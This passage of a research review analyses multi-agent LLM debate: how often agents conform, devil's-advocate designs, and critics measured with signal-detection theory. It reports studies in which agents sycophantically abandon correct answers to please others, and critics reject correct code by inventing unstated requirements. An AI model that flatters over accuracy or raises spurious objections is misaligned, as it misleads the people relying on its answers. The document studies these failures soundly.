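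Qian suggests giving agents different information or tools instead of different attitudes, since agents with the same prompt and similar knowledge have little new information to exchange. This suggestion fits the finding that human groups benefit from dissent when their members know different facts, but the experiment did not test it.

### Giving up right answers

When a question has a right answer, agents can go wrong by refusing to change their answers or by agreeing too readily. *Peacemaker or Troublemaker* (Yao, Shang and colleagues, 2025) studied the second problem with two models, Qwen3-32B and Llama 3.3-70B. Groups of two or three agents debated for five rounds on 1,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a broad set of difficult exam questions, and on the validation set of CommonsenseQA.

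The main measure, the disagreement collapse rate, covers only questions on which the agents disagree at the start and at least one of them is right. It is the share of these questions on which the group fails to agree unanimously on the right answer or, if a judge decides, on which the judge picks a wrong one. A second measure, the negative agreement rate, tracks how often an individual agent abandons a right answer during a disagreement.

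In pairs without a judge, disagreement collapsed on 80–86% of the relevant CommonsenseQA questions and 55–63% of the relevant MMLU-Pro questions. The term "collapse" is slightly misleading, because it also covers groups that still disagree at the end. For example, three agents who finish two to one in favour of the right answer count as a collapse, although their vote would be correct. The rates also exclude many questions, so the 63% for two Qwen agents on MMLU-Pro amounts to only about 10% of all the questions.

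The effect on accuracy was smaller, but all three kinds of pair still scored 1.3 to 4.5 points lower on CommonsenseQA than the better of their two models did alone. Adding a judge roughly halved the collapse rate and brought accuracy back to about the single-agent level. Groups of three also collapsed less often than pairs, though a third agent makes a majority vote possible, which can raise accuracy without any agent being persuaded.

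Yao and colleagues attribute the failures to sycophancy, meaning agreement for the sake of harmony. They had GPT-5-mini score each agent from 0 to 100 for echoing others without independent reasoning, and this score correlated at 0.90 with the negative agreement rate. The correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because they told GPT-5-mini to treat changing a response to match another agent's as a sign of sycophancy, so both measures partly count the same changes. The score also rose over the rounds, and they recommend stopping after two or three.

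### Which mix of personas did best?

Yao and colleagues next varied agreeableness directly, using eight persona prompts that ranged from "troublemaker" (level 1) to "peacemaker" (level 8). They tested every pairing, including agents with no persona, which gave 45 pairings for two copies of one model and 81 for a Qwen–Llama pair.

On CommonsenseQA, two Qwen agents scored between 82.0% and 83.9% depending on their personas, and they scored lowest when both were peacemakers. The best combination was only about a quarter of a percentage point better than using no personas. The Qwen–Llama pair varied more, from 79.0% to 82.1%, against 81.0% without personas. On MMLU-Pro, the gap between the best and worst combinations reached 5.9 percentage points.

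The paper recommends mixing peacemakers with troublemakers, because the best settings often combined the two. In groups of one Llama and two Qwen agents, for example, the best arrangement had one peacemaker and two troublemakers. But the Qwen–Llama pair did best on CommonsenseQA with two troublemakers. The best of 81 combinations will also look good partly by luck when it is chosen and scored on the same questions. The results are stronger evidence against using only peacemakers than for any particular mixture. On CommonsenseQA, even the best pairs without a judge scored below the 85.5% of a single Qwen agent.

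The "troublemaker" prompt is also less combative than its name suggests. It tells the agent to put accuracy and honesty first, even if that means disagreeing. The level 8 prompt tells it to please others, even at the expense of factual accuracy. The scale therefore runs from honesty to flattery, and no point on it resembles a devil's advocate. This may also explain why the best personas added so little, since a model with no persona presumably already prioritizes accuracy.

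### Answers that change without any debate

An agent that changes its answer during a debate might have changed it even without seeing the other agents' answers. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (Hao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested for this with a control that most debate studies lack. Five agents running on GPT-4o, an older model, independently answered 4,900 MMLU-Pro questions. On the 1,040 questions where they disagreed and the data were complete, each agent then answered again under three separate conditions, starting from its original answer each time: reconsidering alone (the control), seeing the others' answers, and seeing their answers and reasoning. This gave 5,200 cases, one for each agent on each question.

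Agents changed their answers in 37.0% of cases when they reconsidered alone, in 46.9% when they saw the others' answers, and in 50.6% when they also saw the reasoning. Most of the changes seen in the debate therefore did not require other agents.

To isolate the other agents' influence, Hao and colleagues looked at the 3,277 cases in which the agent kept its answer when reconsidering alone. In 29.3% of these, it switched to another agent's answer after seeing the others' answers without their reasons. Hao and colleagues call this strict conformity. It comes close to conformity as defined earlier, because the agent saw no arguments that could have persuaded it, although another agent's answer can itself be reasonable evidence.

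Conformity corrected more answers than it spoiled. Of the 960 cases, 349 corrected a wrong answer, 295 spoiled a right one, and 316 replaced one wrong answer with another. The changes agents made only after seeing the others' reasoning were no more reliable. In 487 cases, an agent kept its answer when asked to reconsider and when shown the others' answers alone, but changed it after seeing their reasoning. Of these changes, 146 corrected a wrong answer and 166 spoiled a right one.

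Debate made the group no more accurate than reconsidering alone did. Majority-vote accuracy over all 4,900 questions rose from 76.22% to 77.35% whether agents reconsidered alone or read one another's reasoning. Compared with reconsidering alone, debate corrected 107 majority answers, made 107 correct ones wrong, and used 57% more tokens (the units of text that models process). The debate was a single round among copies of one model, so longer or more varied debates could turn out differently.

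The control matters more for some models than for others. Qwen3-Plus changed its answer in 74.1% of cases when it reconsidered alone but in only 47.8% when it saw the other agents' answers, so seeing them seems to have made it less likely to change its answer. DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed its answer in only 11.9% of cases when it reconsidered alone. Attributing every change during debate to the other agents would therefore overstate their influence on both models, but probably much more for Qwen3-Plus.

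### Why agents hold firm or give way

How often an agent switches answers depends heavily on how many allies it has. The table shows how often Hao and colleagues' agents switched from right to wrong, or from wrong to right, by adopting another agent's answer. It covers only agents that had kept their answer when reconsidering alone. The columns on wrong answers include only those that could see at least one right answer.

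| Others (of four) sharing the agent's answer | Right answer spoiled: answers only | Right answer spoiled: with reasoning | Wrong answer corrected: answers only | Wrong answer corrected: with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 68.4% | 95.9% | 60.1% | 75.8% |
| 1 | 41.6% | 61.3% | 47.9% | 73.1% |
| 2 | 22.4% | 24.9% | 34.0% | 43.5% |
| 3 | 6.3% | 6.5% | 18.9% | 14.8% |

An agent that was the only one with the right answer nearly always gave it up after reading the others' reasoning. After adjusting for the number of allies, agents moved towards right answers more often than towards wrong ones, by about 8 to 9 points, so they had some ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. But among the agents that were wrong and had kept their answer when reconsidering alone, 49% had no chance to use that ability, because no other agent showed them a right answer.

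Agents also change their answers less often when their earlier answers are visible to them. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked the model Gemma 3 12B to choose between two latitudes for a city, then gave it the answer and accuracy rating of a fictional second model. When this advice contradicted Gemma's first answer, Gemma switched in 85.0% of cases if that answer was hidden and 39.2% if it was visible.

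Qian's probabilities show a similar effect. Qwen3.8-27B assigned the option it chose an average probability of 45.9% before it had stated an answer, and 93.0% once its own answer was in the text it was reading. The comparison probably exaggerates the effect, because the model reasoned before choosing but had to give these probabilities without reasoning.

Contrary advice still has too much influence. On a question with two options, an agent should keep its answer when it is more likely to be right than its adviser. But when Gemma's first answer was hidden and it was told that the adviser was right 50% of the time, it was more likely to keep its answer than to switch only if its confidence was above 77%. With an adviser that was right 70% of the time, the threshold was 96%. On average, opposing advice moved Gemma's confidence 2.6 times as far as it should have, while supporting advice had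 about the right effect. Kumaran and colleagues found the same overreaction in GPT-4o.

Labels add to this. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *When Identity Skews Debate*, paired agents that disagreed and measured how often each adopted the other's previous answer (conformity) or repeated its own (obstinacy). In their model of debate, the gap between the two is

conformity − obstinacy = [(b₂ − b₁) + (w₂ − w₁)] / B

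Here b₁ and b₂ are the weights the agent gives its own answer and the other agent's based on its beliefs, w₁ and w₂ are the extra weights it gives each answer because of whose it is, and B is the total weight on all possible answers. If nobody tells the agent which answer is its own, it has no basis for making w₁ and w₂ differ. Any remaining preference between the answers comes from its beliefs, and between two copies of one model those preferences should cancel out on average.

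This is roughly what happened when Choi and colleagues removed the labels. With labels, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model answering medical exam questions adopted the other agent's answer 80% of the time and repeated its own 19% of the time. Without them, it adopted the other agent's answer 51% of the time and repeated its own 49% of the time. In that test, removing the labels made agents abandon right answers 64% less often and correct wrong ones only 15% less often. The labels had biased models toward the other agent in 18 of 20 combinations of model and task.

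This result is compatible with Kumaran and colleagues' finding that seeing its own answer makes a model stick to it. A model can gain confidence from reading its own answer and still defer too much to whatever another agent wrote. The studies also changed different things. Kumaran and colleagues removed the model's answer, while Choi and colleagues left both answers in place and removed only the names.

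The wording of the request also matters. When Hao and colleagues showed GPT-4o its previous answers to difficult science questions and told it to answer again, it changed 8.8% of them. Telling it to "reconsider" raised this to 16.7%. Qian told members not to change their position merely because someone asked them to report it, whereas Yao and colleagues offered the other agents' solutions "as additional advice" and asked for an answer. Some of the difference between Qian's stubborn agents and Yao's compliant ones probably comes from these instructions, as well as from the different models and questions.

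Stronger models are better at resisting a mistaken majority, at least on problems they can check. In *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (Wu, Li and Li, 2025), agents solved logic puzzles by discussing one character at a time and deciding whether each was a truth-teller, a liar or a spy. Agents that began in a correct majority stayed right more than 97% of the time. When they began in a wrong majority, Gemini 2.5 Flash agents reached the right answer in 34.4% of cases, while agents using the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite did so in as few as 3.6%.

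These debates changed many answers for the better. On the smallest puzzles, the share of agents with a fully correct solution rose from 35% to 77%. Wu and colleagues didn't test agents that worked through the puzzle again alone, one character at a time, so some of this gain may come from the reworking rather than the debate.

Models adopt a wrong answer more often when it comes with a plausible argument. Hao and colleagues tested this on 500 cases chosen because GPT-4o seemed likely to give way. They presented the right answer to each model as its own earlier answer, then showed it another agent's wrong answer. GPT-4o adopted the wrong answer 64% of the time when it came without reasons and 87% of the time when it came with a plausible but mistaken argument about that question. DeepSeek-V4-Flash gave way much less often, but its rate also rose, from 20% to 37%, and Qwen3-Plus went from 23%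 to 54%. An agent assigned to defend a wrong answer has to produce this kind of argument.

Telling agents to be more independent does not solve the problem. Hao and colleagues gave such an instruction to the fifth of agents that seemed most likely to adopt another agent's answer. Harmful adoptions fell by 1.4 points, but beneficial ones fell by 2.1, and accuracy did not detectably improve. A similar instruction raised accuracy by 14.6 points when the researchers gave it only to agents that were already right and at high risk of changing their answer, but selecting those agents required the answer key, which is unavailable outside an experiment.

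## Does a devil's advocate correct more answers than it spoils?

A devil's advocate has to argue for a wrong answer whenever the current answer is right, so it risks spoiling correct answers. The argument for using one anyway is that a model that has settled on a wrong answer may never reconsider unless something forces it to.

### The original design and its gains

*Encouraging Divergent Thinking in Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Debate* calls this failure "degeneration of thought". Once a model is confident in an answer, asking it to reflect produces no new ideas, even if the answer is wrong. When a model reflected on its answer of 3 to the rolling circle problem, it rechecked its formula, found nothing wrong and kept the answer.

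The paper's remedy is to give the job of looking for the new idea to the negative debater, which speaks second and must give its own answer. The judge then either ends the debate by picking an answer or calls for another round. After three rounds, it must pick an answer.

The researchers tried this on 200 arithmetic questions with tempting wrong answers. In one, Alice walks up a hill at 1 metre per second and down at 3, and the solver has to find her average speed, which is 1.5, not 2. GPT-3.5 alone got 26% of the questions right, compared with 29.5% with self-consistency and 37% with debate. The stronger GPT-4 got 51% without debate. The researchers also tested Chinese sentences that are easy to translate too literally. For example, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both translated a sentence about destroying an enemy division as eating it up. On sentences with ambiguous words, professional translators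 rated GPT-3.5's work 3.14 out of 5 without debate and 3.78 with it, compared with 3.41 for GPT-4.

These models are long out of date, and both tests consist of questions on which the obvious answer is wrong. The paper's nicknames for the debaters reflect this choice of questions. The first speaker is the devil and the second is the angel, because the second is expected to correct the first.

The same paper contains early signs that opposition can go too far. Debaters told to disagree on every point did so 98.8% of the time, but at least one of the other three settings tested produced better translations. Forcing the debate to continue after the judge would have stopped it made the translations worse.

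### An opponent that contradicts right answers

*Should we be going MAD?* (Smit, Grinsztajn and colleagues, 2024) compared this design with six other ways of prompting GPT-3.5 on seven sets of questions. The paper calls the design Multi-Persona and swaps the nicknames, so the angel answers first and the devil contradicts it.

Smit and colleagues compared each debate's final answer with the first agent's initial answer. Averaged over all the question sets, debate without roles raised accuracy substantially, but Multi-Persona lowered it. They attribute the drop to the devil's advocate, which contradicted the first agent even when the first agent was right. On MedQA, a set of 1,273 questions from the US medical licensing exam, Multi-Persona's best configuration scored 58%. The best single agent scored 60%, and Medprompt, which takes a vote among several answers, scored 65%.

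The researchers then added a sentence to the devil's prompt telling it to agree with the other agents a given percentage of the time. A language model can't follow such a percentage exactly, but changing it did affect how often the two agents agreed in the first round. On 376 of the medical questions, raising the percentage improved Multi-Persona's accuracy by about 15%. The same instruction improved debate without roles by about 5% and hardly affected a third debate system. With the percentage set at 90%, Multi-Persona went from the worst of the systems to the best on the whole of MedQA.

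The 376 questions were part of MedQA, so the researchers chose the setting partly on questions they then used to test it. The setting also worked for GPT-4 but not for Mixtral 8x7B. More importantly, an agent that agrees 90% of the time is hardly a devil's advocate, and most of the improvement probably came from removing the opposition. Still, the system did better than a single agent, so a second agent that objects only occasionally may be worth having.

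The pattern reversed on 50 of the counter-intuitive arithmetic problems, where Multi-Persona did better when the devil disagreed more. But each of those problems counts for two percentage points. Smit and colleagues had also turned them into multiple-choice questions with only two options, the right answer and the tempting wrong one, so a devil that contradicted the wrong answer automatically chose the right one.

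### Why first answers matter so much

The accuracy-change formula, (1 − a)c − as, explains most of the reversal. Suppose that the judge is no good at telling right from wrong and sides with the opponent in a share w of debates, whatever the truth. On a question with two options, the correction rate c and the spoiling rate s are then both w, and accuracy changes by

(1 − a)w − aw = w(1 − 2a)

This is positive only if a, the share of first answers that are right, is below one half. With four options, the opponent also has to find the right alternative. If it picks at random from the other three, c falls to w/3, and opposition corrects more answers than it spoils only if fewer than a quarter of the first answers are right. Real opponents and judges do better than this, which raises the threshold, but they have to do much better to produce a net gain on questions that the model usually gets right.

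In the 2023 arithmetic test, debate could have raised accuracy even if the opponent spoiled many right answers, because there were few to spoil. GPT-3.5 alone answered 52 of the 200 questions correctly, and debate brought the total to 74. If the first answers in the debates were about as good as GPT-3.5's answers alone, the opponent could have spoiled half of the right answers, 26 of them, and still reached 74 by correcting 48 of the 148 wrong ones. At the same rates, with 180 right answers at the start, it would have spoiled 90 and corrected 6 or 7, and accuracy would have fallen from 90% to about 48%.

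Other results from Smit and colleagues fit this explanation. They ran each system with the settings that had worked best on other question sets of the same type, medical or non-medical. On the medical sets, where the best single agents scored 60% to 76%, only Multi-Persona did worse than a single agent. On three harder non-medical sets, where the best single agents scored 33% to 50%, every system except Multi-Persona and self-consistency did worse than a single agent.

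To use this, a designer needs to know how often the first answers are right. That changes with every new model, since questions that GPT-3.5 got wrong may be easy for its successors. A devil's advocate prompt that improves one model's answers could therefore make a later model's answers worse.

### Tests on newer models

*Debate Only When Necessary* (Eo, Moon and colleagues, 2025) tested the 2023 design on five newer models, from Llama-3.1 8B to Qwen-2.5 72B. One question set had 756 reasoning problems based on stories, such as murder mysteries, and the other had 229 yes/no questions that require several unstated steps. In all ten combinations of model and question set, the debate scored 1.3 to 26.2 points lower than a single answer from the same model. Llama-3.1 8B fell from 70.7% to 44.5% on the yes/no questions, which is worse than guessing. GPT-4o-mini and the two 8-billion-parameter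 models lost more on both sets than the two models with 70 billion parameters or more.

Eo and colleagues also counted how answers to the yes/no questions changed for GPT-4o-mini, the two larger models and a mixed panel, and found that 49% to 71% of the changes went from right to wrong. As in the two-option arithmetic problems, the opponent had only one alternative, but here the models usually started out right.

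Debate without roles did not cause this damage. On the yes/no questions, it scored at most 0.7 points below the single answer and at most about three points above it for every model. This suggests that the opponent caused the damage, although the two systems also differed in other ways. Three agents voted in the debate without roles, while a judge decided the debate between opposing sides.

*iMAD* (Fan, Yoon and Ji, 2025) reports much better results with the same three roles. The prompt tells the negative debater to disagree "when warranted", and it may openly agree instead. This makes it closer to a critic that can report finding no fault, except that it must name a rival answer whenever it objects. The affirmative debater may also change its answer. The table shows the results for Gemini 2.0 Flash, with correction and spoiling rates calculated from the paper's breakdown of outcomes.

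| Questions | Right at start | Correction rate | Spoiling rate | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical exam (MedQA) | 76.6% | 50.9% | 8.6% | +5.3 |
| Mixed exam subjects (MMLU) | 86.8% | 52.3% | 4.8% | +2.7 |
| School maths (GSM8K) | 71.3% | 66.6% | 19.6% | +5.1 |
| Pictures, outside knowledge needed (OKVQA) | 88.3% | 41.9% | 3.9% | +1.5 |
| Everyday pictures (VQA-v2) | 77.5% | 40.9% | 7.4% | +3.5 |
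| School science (ScienceQA) | 86.0% | 56.4% | 5.2% | +3.4 |

Debate improved accuracy on all six sets. The share of wrong answers it corrected was at least three times the share of right answers it spoiled, and usually far more. A system needs that gap when most first answers are right, because it has more answers to spoil than to correct. The margin was narrow on some sets. At the correction and spoiling rates for OKVQA, debate would break even if 92% of first answers were right, and 88% of Gemini's were.

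The words "when warranted" may explain why these results differ from those of Eo and colleagues, but the two studies also used different models and questions. That explanation fits what Smit and colleagues found when they let the devil agree more often. None of these experiments removes only the adversary. Smit and colleagues' agreement setting comes closest, because it changes only the instruction about how often to agree.

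### Calling in the opponent only when the answer is in doubt

If an opponent helps where first answers are often wrong, a system could use one only for answers that look doubtful. Baba and Chudziak (2026) tested this in *From Argument Components to Graphs* with Google's Gemini 2.5 models. The models read two passages from a student essay and decided whether the first supports the second, attacks it or does neither. One agent estimated the probability of each label. Two debaters then argued for the two most likely labels, and a judge decided.

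When the system debated all 2,407 pairs of passages, it improved 249 labels and worsened 236, almost no net gain for a great deal of computation. When it debated only the 332 pairs on which the first agent's confidence was 70% or lower, it improved 84 labels and worsened 48. Subtracting these from the totals implies that debates over the more confident labels improved 165 and worsened 188.

The threshold made the debate useful, though probably less useful than these figures suggest. Baba and Chudziak picked 70% after comparing several thresholds on the same essays. The judge was also a stronger model than the first agent, so some of the corrections may have come from its own ability rather than from the debate. On the paper's main measure, which gives each of the three labels equal weight, the selective debate scored 0.585 and the judge's model working alone scored 0.578. Baba and Chudziak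 did not test whether chance could explain that difference.

A similar trigger made the 2023 design less harmful, but it still did worse than no debate. When Eo and colleagues skipped the debate for confident answers to the yes/no questions, Llama-3.3 70B rose from 79.0% to 79.9% and Qwen-2.5 72B from 73.8% to 76.9%. With a single answer and no debate, they scored 80.4% and 78.4%.

Confidence scores are a poor guide to when to hold a debate because models often give high scores to wrong answers. Fan and colleagues found that wrong answers sometimes scored higher than right ones. They instead have the first agent argue against its own answer before any debate starts. A program then extracts 41 features from the result, such as hedging words, contrasting words like "however" and the length of the question. A small neural network, trained on two other sets of questions, uses these features to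 decide whether to hold a debate.

On MedQA, this system debated only 13.5% of the questions and scored 82.0%, about the same as the 81.9% from debating every question, while using about a third of the tokens. The debates it skipped would have corrected 4.8% of all answers and spoiled 4.9%. On school maths, it scored 84.8%, against 76.4% for debating every question, mainly because it avoided most of the debates that would have spoiled a right answer. Forced disagreement was useful even before a debate began, because the way a model argued against itself helped to show whether its answer was unreliable.

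Challenging agents when they agree too quickly, the opposite policy, is also plausible, because copies of one model can all make the same mistake, which neither a vote nor a check for disagreement will reveal. None of the experiments above used quick agreement as the trigger. The closest evidence comes from Hu, Shen and Lakshmipathi (2026), in *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases*. They asked two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Ministral 3 8B, 300 questions that require combining several facts. They had each model answer every question three times, then put its answers to a vote. Separately, two agents with no assigned sides debated every question by criticising each other's answers. The table groups the debates by how closely the three answers in the vote had agreed.

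| Model and votes | Questions | Vote right | Corrected by debate | Spoiled by debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, unanimous | 127 | 52% | 17 | 18 |
| Llama, two to one | 99 | 43% | 14 | 17 |
| Llama, all different | 74 | 16% | 16 | 2 |
| Ministral, unanimous | 98 | 74% | 5 | 8 |
| Ministral, two to one | 109 | 52% | 8 | 16 |
| Ministral, all different | 93 | 19% | 14 | 9 |

Debating unanimous answers did slightly more harm than good. For Llama, it corrected about 28% of the wrong answers and spoiled about 27% of the right ones. Hu and colleagues conclude that disagreement among the votes shows where debate is safe but not where it is useful. However, when Ministral's three votes all differed, debate still spoiled about half of the right answers. It corrected more answers than it spoiled because so few were right to begin with.

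Debate can correct some unanimous mistakes. The paper says that 66% of the questions on which debate helped Llama had unanimous but wrong votes. Its own breakdown gives 17 out of 47, or 36%, and the 66% figure also includes two-to-one votes. A system that debates only when the votes differ will still leave those 17 mistakes uncorrected.

A simple challenge does not identify the wrong answers either. Hu and colleagues asked Llama to criticise each of its 127 unanimous answers and then decide whether to keep it. Llama changed all 127, so the challenge did not distinguish wrong answers from right ones. Llama may just have been complying with the format, since the prompt demanded a reason why the answer might be wrong.

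Holding a debate only when all three votes differed raised accuracy by 1.3 points for Llama and 1.7 for Ministral, compared with the better of always voting and always debating. Neither gain is statistically reliable. Choosing perfectly between the vote and the debate on each question would have added 12.3 points for Llama and 9.0 for Ministral, but the signals these researchers tried captured little of that potential gain. Today's best models are far stronger than these two, and an agent that can check an objection with a calculation or a search may do better.

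### The advantage of speaking last

A devil's advocate normally speaks after the answer it attacks, and the order of speakers has its own effect. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Key Decision-Makers in Multi-Agent Debates*, studied this effect in debates with no personas or assigned sides. Ten copies of a model each answered a question, read all the answers and then answered again. The researchers changed only the order of the agents. They call the agents "roles", but the agents differed only in the answers they had reached.

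The best order, which the paper calls "Truth Last", puts the agents with the right answer at the end. The paper's summary reports gains of up to 22% on reasoning tasks, and its full results include a gain of 24.4 points. The table shows four of the results as percentages of correct answers.

| Model and task | Ordinary debate | Truth Last | Most-shared answer last | Self-consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
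| Qwen2.5-3B, logic puzzles | 41.2 | 64.0 | 50.0 | 54.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, geometric shapes | 65.2 | 89.6 | 74.8 | 74.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini, logic puzzles | 87.2 | 90.4 | 89.2 | 82.4 |
| Qwen-plus, logic puzzles | 94.0 | 94.0 | 94.4 | 92.0 |

Truth Last is not a usable method, because arranging the agents requires knowing which answers are right, and a system that knew this would not need a debate. The gains, which are largest for weak models, measure how strongly the models favour whatever they read last.

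Zhang and colleagues therefore approximate the right answer by the one that most agents share. Before each round of debate, the program gives agent i the score

score of i = sum, over every other agent k, of the probability that i and k give the same answer

and sorts the agents so that the highest score comes last. In a single debate, this amounts to counting how many other agents gave the same answer. The gains over ordinary debate were at most 9.6 points and mostly below 4. In several cases, including the first row of the table, plain self-consistency did better. That makes sense, since the method takes the answer that would win a vote and gives it the most persuasive position. If the most common answer is wrong, the method promotes the error.

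Another of their experiments shows that wrong answers also benefit from coming last. For each of several questions, they prepared 40 agents with the right answer and 40 with a wrong one, then placed the right agents first and added wrong ones after them. Twenty wrong agents were enough to shift the result by 50%, despite being outnumbered two to one.

An opponent that always speaks second may therefore win some debates because of its position. In the 2023 translation debates, with GPT-4 in all three roles, the judge chose the negative side 124 times and the affirmative side 67 times, with 9 ties. *Encouraging Divergent Thinking in Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Debate* attributes this to the affirmative side's mistakes, which the negative side was there to correct. Speaking second could account for some of the gap, but it was not decisive, because GPT-4 won 120 to 77 as the affirmative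 side against the weaker GPT-3.5. An advantage from position alone raises both the correction rate and the spoiling rate, so it does the most damage where first answers are usually right. A designer could measure this advantage by rerunning each debate with the opponent's argument first.

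## Does a critic told to find faults find real ones?

Unlike a devil's advocate, a critic may report that an answer is sound. That should leave more right answers unchanged, provided the critic can tell right answers from wrong ones. If it can't, telling it to look for faults will just produce more objections to both. Counting only the faults a critic catches hides this problem, because a critic that objects to everything gets a perfect score, as the Llama model that changed all 127 of the answers it had to criticise would have.

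### Better discrimination or a lower threshold

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out faint signals, measures these two things separately. When a critic flags faulty work, that is a hit, and when it flags sound work, that is a false alarm. H is the share of faulty items that the critic flags, and F is the share of sound items that it flags. The theory assumes that every item looks suspicious to some degree and that the critic flags the items above a threshold. If suspicion follows a bell curve for faulty work and another of the same width for sound work, the distance between the two curves is

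d′ = z(H) − z(F)

where z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve, so that z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. This distance, called sensitivity, is 0 for a critic that flags sound and faulty work equally often. The threshold, or criterion, is

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

and a lower value means that the critic flags things more readily.

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 answers contain a fault, and that a critic flags 60% of the faulty answers and 10% of the sound ones. Its d′, a measure of how well it tells faulty answers from sound ones, is about 1.54. A prompt that made the critic more suspicious could raise its hit rate to 84% and its false-alarm rate to 30% without changing d′. The critic would then catch 24 more faults and raise 180 more false alarms. An experiment that measured only hits would show a gain of 24 percentage points, although the critic would be no better at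 telling faulty answers from sound ones. If the system revised every flagged answer, it would risk spoiling 180 more sound ones.

A low threshold can still be the right choice when a missed fault would do serious harm and flags are quick to check. False flags become a bigger problem when faults are rare, because most flags are then false. In the example, 40% of the first prompt's flags are correct, compared with 24% of the second's. *Refute-or-Promote* (2026) recounts that curl, a widely used program for transferring data, permanently ended its rewards for bug reports after AI-generated submissions pushed the share of confirmed reports below 5%.

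### A sceptic, an advocate and a domain expert

Ji (2026), in *More Debate, Same Evidence*, tested a panel of three agents that decided whether the supplied evidence supported a claim. The sceptic looked for contradictions, unsupported details and gaps in the evidence. The advocate accepted paraphrases and direct inferences, and the domain expert checked that the evidence covered the names, quantities and relations in the claim. All three ran on GPT-5.5 Chat and saw the same evidence. They judged each claim independently, read one another's arguments and then judged it again. Under fixed rules, any two matching final votes decided the verdict, and the sceptic could veto a claim only if no two votes matched.

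Ji tested the panel on 1,950 examples from six datasets, running every example in all six speaking orders. In each dataset, half the claims were supported and half were unsupported. Ji compared the panel with a single agent that used a different model, GPT-5 mini. In the table, a hit is an unsupported claim that the system rejected, and a false alarm is a supported claim that it did not accept. The hits, false alarms and d′ are calculated from Ji's figures for accuracy and for recall of supported claims.

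| Dataset | Change in accuracy (points) | Hits, single agent → panel | False alarms, single agent → panel | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VitaminC (edited Wikipedia facts) | +8.5 | 95.2% → 94.2% | 41.6% → 23.6% | 1.88 → 2.29 |
| Composed (four claims joined) | +2.0 | 96.8% → 97.2% | 99.8% → 96.2% | not meaningful |
| RAGTruth (answers written from retrieved documents) | +2.0 | 43.9% → 54.7% | 16.3% → 23.1% | 0.83 → 0.85 |
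| HaluEval (answers to questions) | +0.5 | 80.7% → 79.3% | 15.9% → 13.5% | 1.87 → 1.92 |
| WiCE (Wikipedia claims) | −2.0 | 78.1% → 82.3% | 12.5% → 20.5% | 1.93 → 1.75 |
| SciFact (scientific claims) | −4.4 | 92.6% → 90.9% | 30.0% → 37.1% | 1.97 → 1.66 |

Only the gains on VitaminC and Composed and the loss on SciFact were statistically reliable. The gain on Composed means little, because the panel's accuracy there was only 50.5%, about chance. A joined claim counted as supported only if all four of its parts were, and both systems accepted almost none of the supported claims.

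RAGTruth shows how a panel can catch more errors without becoming more discerning. It caught 54.7% of the unsupported answers, against 43.9% for the single agent, which looks like a success for the sceptic. But it also accepted fewer of the supported answers, 76.9% instead of 83.7%. The calculation for the single agent and then the panel is

z(0.439) − z(0.163) = −0.153 + 0.982 = 0.829

z(0.547) − z(0.231) = 0.118 + 0.736 = 0.854

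so d′ barely moved, while the threshold c fell from about 0.57 to 0.31. These values are approximate. Ji counted an abstention as an error, so some of the "false alarms" are supported claims on which the panel gave no verdict. The two systems also used different models, so even the small rise in d′ may have nothing to do with the roles.

Ji concludes that the panel mainly shifted the balance between accepting and rejecting claims, which fits the results on RAGTruth well but not on every dataset. On SciFact, the panel did worse with both supported and unsupported claims, and on VitaminC it removed many false alarms while losing almost no hits. The better model may explain the gain on VitaminC. When Ji used a reasoning model as the single agent, the panel's 8.5-point gain became a 1.3-point loss.

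The second round added few new arguments. Ji converted the arguments into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, and measured how far each second-round argument lay from everything said in the first round. The median distance was 0.068, where 0 means no difference. This measure could miss a short but decisive remark, such as one pointing out a wrong date. Reading the earlier arguments also helped somewhat on WiCE, where the panel scored 83.6% with the full history and 78.8% when Ji hid it. The single GPT-5 mini agent scored 82.8%.

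The three agents also tended to be wrong about the same claims. Across all the datasets, the error correlation was 0.516 between the sceptic and the advocate, 0.645 between the sceptic and the expert, and 0.858 between the advocate and the expert. The sceptic's errors differed most from the others', at least on some datasets. Their correlation with the advocate's was 0.288 on WiCE but 0.983 on Composed. The panel's rules made poor use of this difference, because the advocate and the expert tended to make the same errors and could together outvote the sceptic.

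Ji tested whether better-written personas would help by having a program study the panel's failures and rewrite the role prompts. On 120 new examples, the original prompts scored 53.3% and the best of seven alternatives scored 59.2%. In that version, the sceptic had instructions not to reject valid paraphrases and to call a claim unsupported, rather than abstain, when support was missing. It gained seven right answers and lost none, but all seven had been abstentions under the original prompts. A second test found a similar gain of 5 points. However, the first result was no longer statistically significant after correcting for the seven alternatives tested, and repeated runs of the original prompts differed by about 3.3 points.

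The panel got 49 of the 120 examples wrong with every version of the prompts. Forty of these errors were false alarms, in which the panel rejected a supported claim.

### Prompts that produce more objections

Ji changed the model and the roles together, but other experiments changed only the critic's instructions. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, gave five models a description of a programming task and a correct or buggy program, and asked whether the program met the description. Some prompts asked only for yes or no, while others also asked the model to explain and fix any fault. On one set of tasks, the longest prompt reduced the number of buggy programs that GPT-4o accepted from 19 to almost none, but increased the number of correct programs it rejected from 184 to 451.

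When models rejected correct code, nearly half of their explanations were broad claims of a logic error, often without an example of an input on which the code would fail. Another 14% relied on requirements that were not in the task description. Asking a model for a fix presumably suggests to it that the code is wrong.

In *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (Dong, 2026), GPT-5.6 Terra audited programs that had passed the tests it could see, though some failed a hidden set. Over eight readings of each program, it flagged 30.0% of the faulty programs and 16.0% of the correct ones. A one-sentence instruction to find what the visible tests did not cover raised the first rate by 30.9 percentage points and the second by 20.7.

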